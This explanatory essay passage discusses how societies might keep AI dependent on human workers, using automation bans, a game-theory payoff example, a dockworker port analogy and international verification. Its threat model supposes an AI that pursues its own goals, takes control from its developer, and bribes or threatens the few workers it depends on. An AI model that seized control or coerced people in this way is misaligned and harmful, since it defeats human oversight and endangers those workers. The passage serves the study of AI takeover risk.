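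Today's agreements are also mostly with companies. A contract with Google would not bind a future AI system that pursued its own goals and had taken control from Google. People would need either to build the promise into the system, which would itself be a form of alignment, or to have an enforcer that the system could not outwit. Mohseni argues for setting up such arrangements early, because people who wait will have to negotiate even how promises are enforced from a weaker position.

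### Deliberately keeping people necessary

Governments could try to preserve AI's dependence on people by banning fully automated chip factories or requiring people to operate power plants. To work, such a rule would have to protect jobs that machines could not quickly take over. For example, requiring a person to press a button that a machine could press would make the owner pay a wage without making AI depend on anyone.

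Competition works against such rules. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate because it would make production faster and cheaper. If a supplier held back, an AI company could take over that step itself.

Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion while both employ people. If one automates, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $4 billion. If both do, customers get most of the savings and each company earns $7 billion. Each company earns more by automating, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if neither automated than if both did. A fine for automating could change this, but if inspectors caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion to outweigh the $4 billion gain from automating alone.

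Dockworkers solved a smaller version of this problem. Their East and Gulf Coast contract covers about 35 ports, so no port can win business from the others by automating fully. Overseas ports are poor substitutes, since a ship carrying goods for New York cannot conveniently unload them in Rotterdam. AI companies have more choice of location, because a data centre can serve customers on another continent. An agreement to keep people necessary would therefore have to include every country that could build its own AI production stack, and each country would have to let the others inspect its factories.

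Countries would also worry about their security. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of war before one country develops superintelligent AI, because its rivals could not trust its promises about how it would behave afterwards. The same distrust would make countries reluctant to limit their own automation. A government that kept people in its factories while a rival secretly replaced them could end up with a weaker army as well as a smaller economy.

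The agreement would be easier to enforce if it covered only one or two essential functions, such as running power plants. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and the rest of the economy could still benefit from automation. But AI would then depend on fewer people, whom it could more easily bribe or threaten. These workers would need protection from coercion. The public would also need some control over them, because otherwise they could use their position to get better terms only for themselves.
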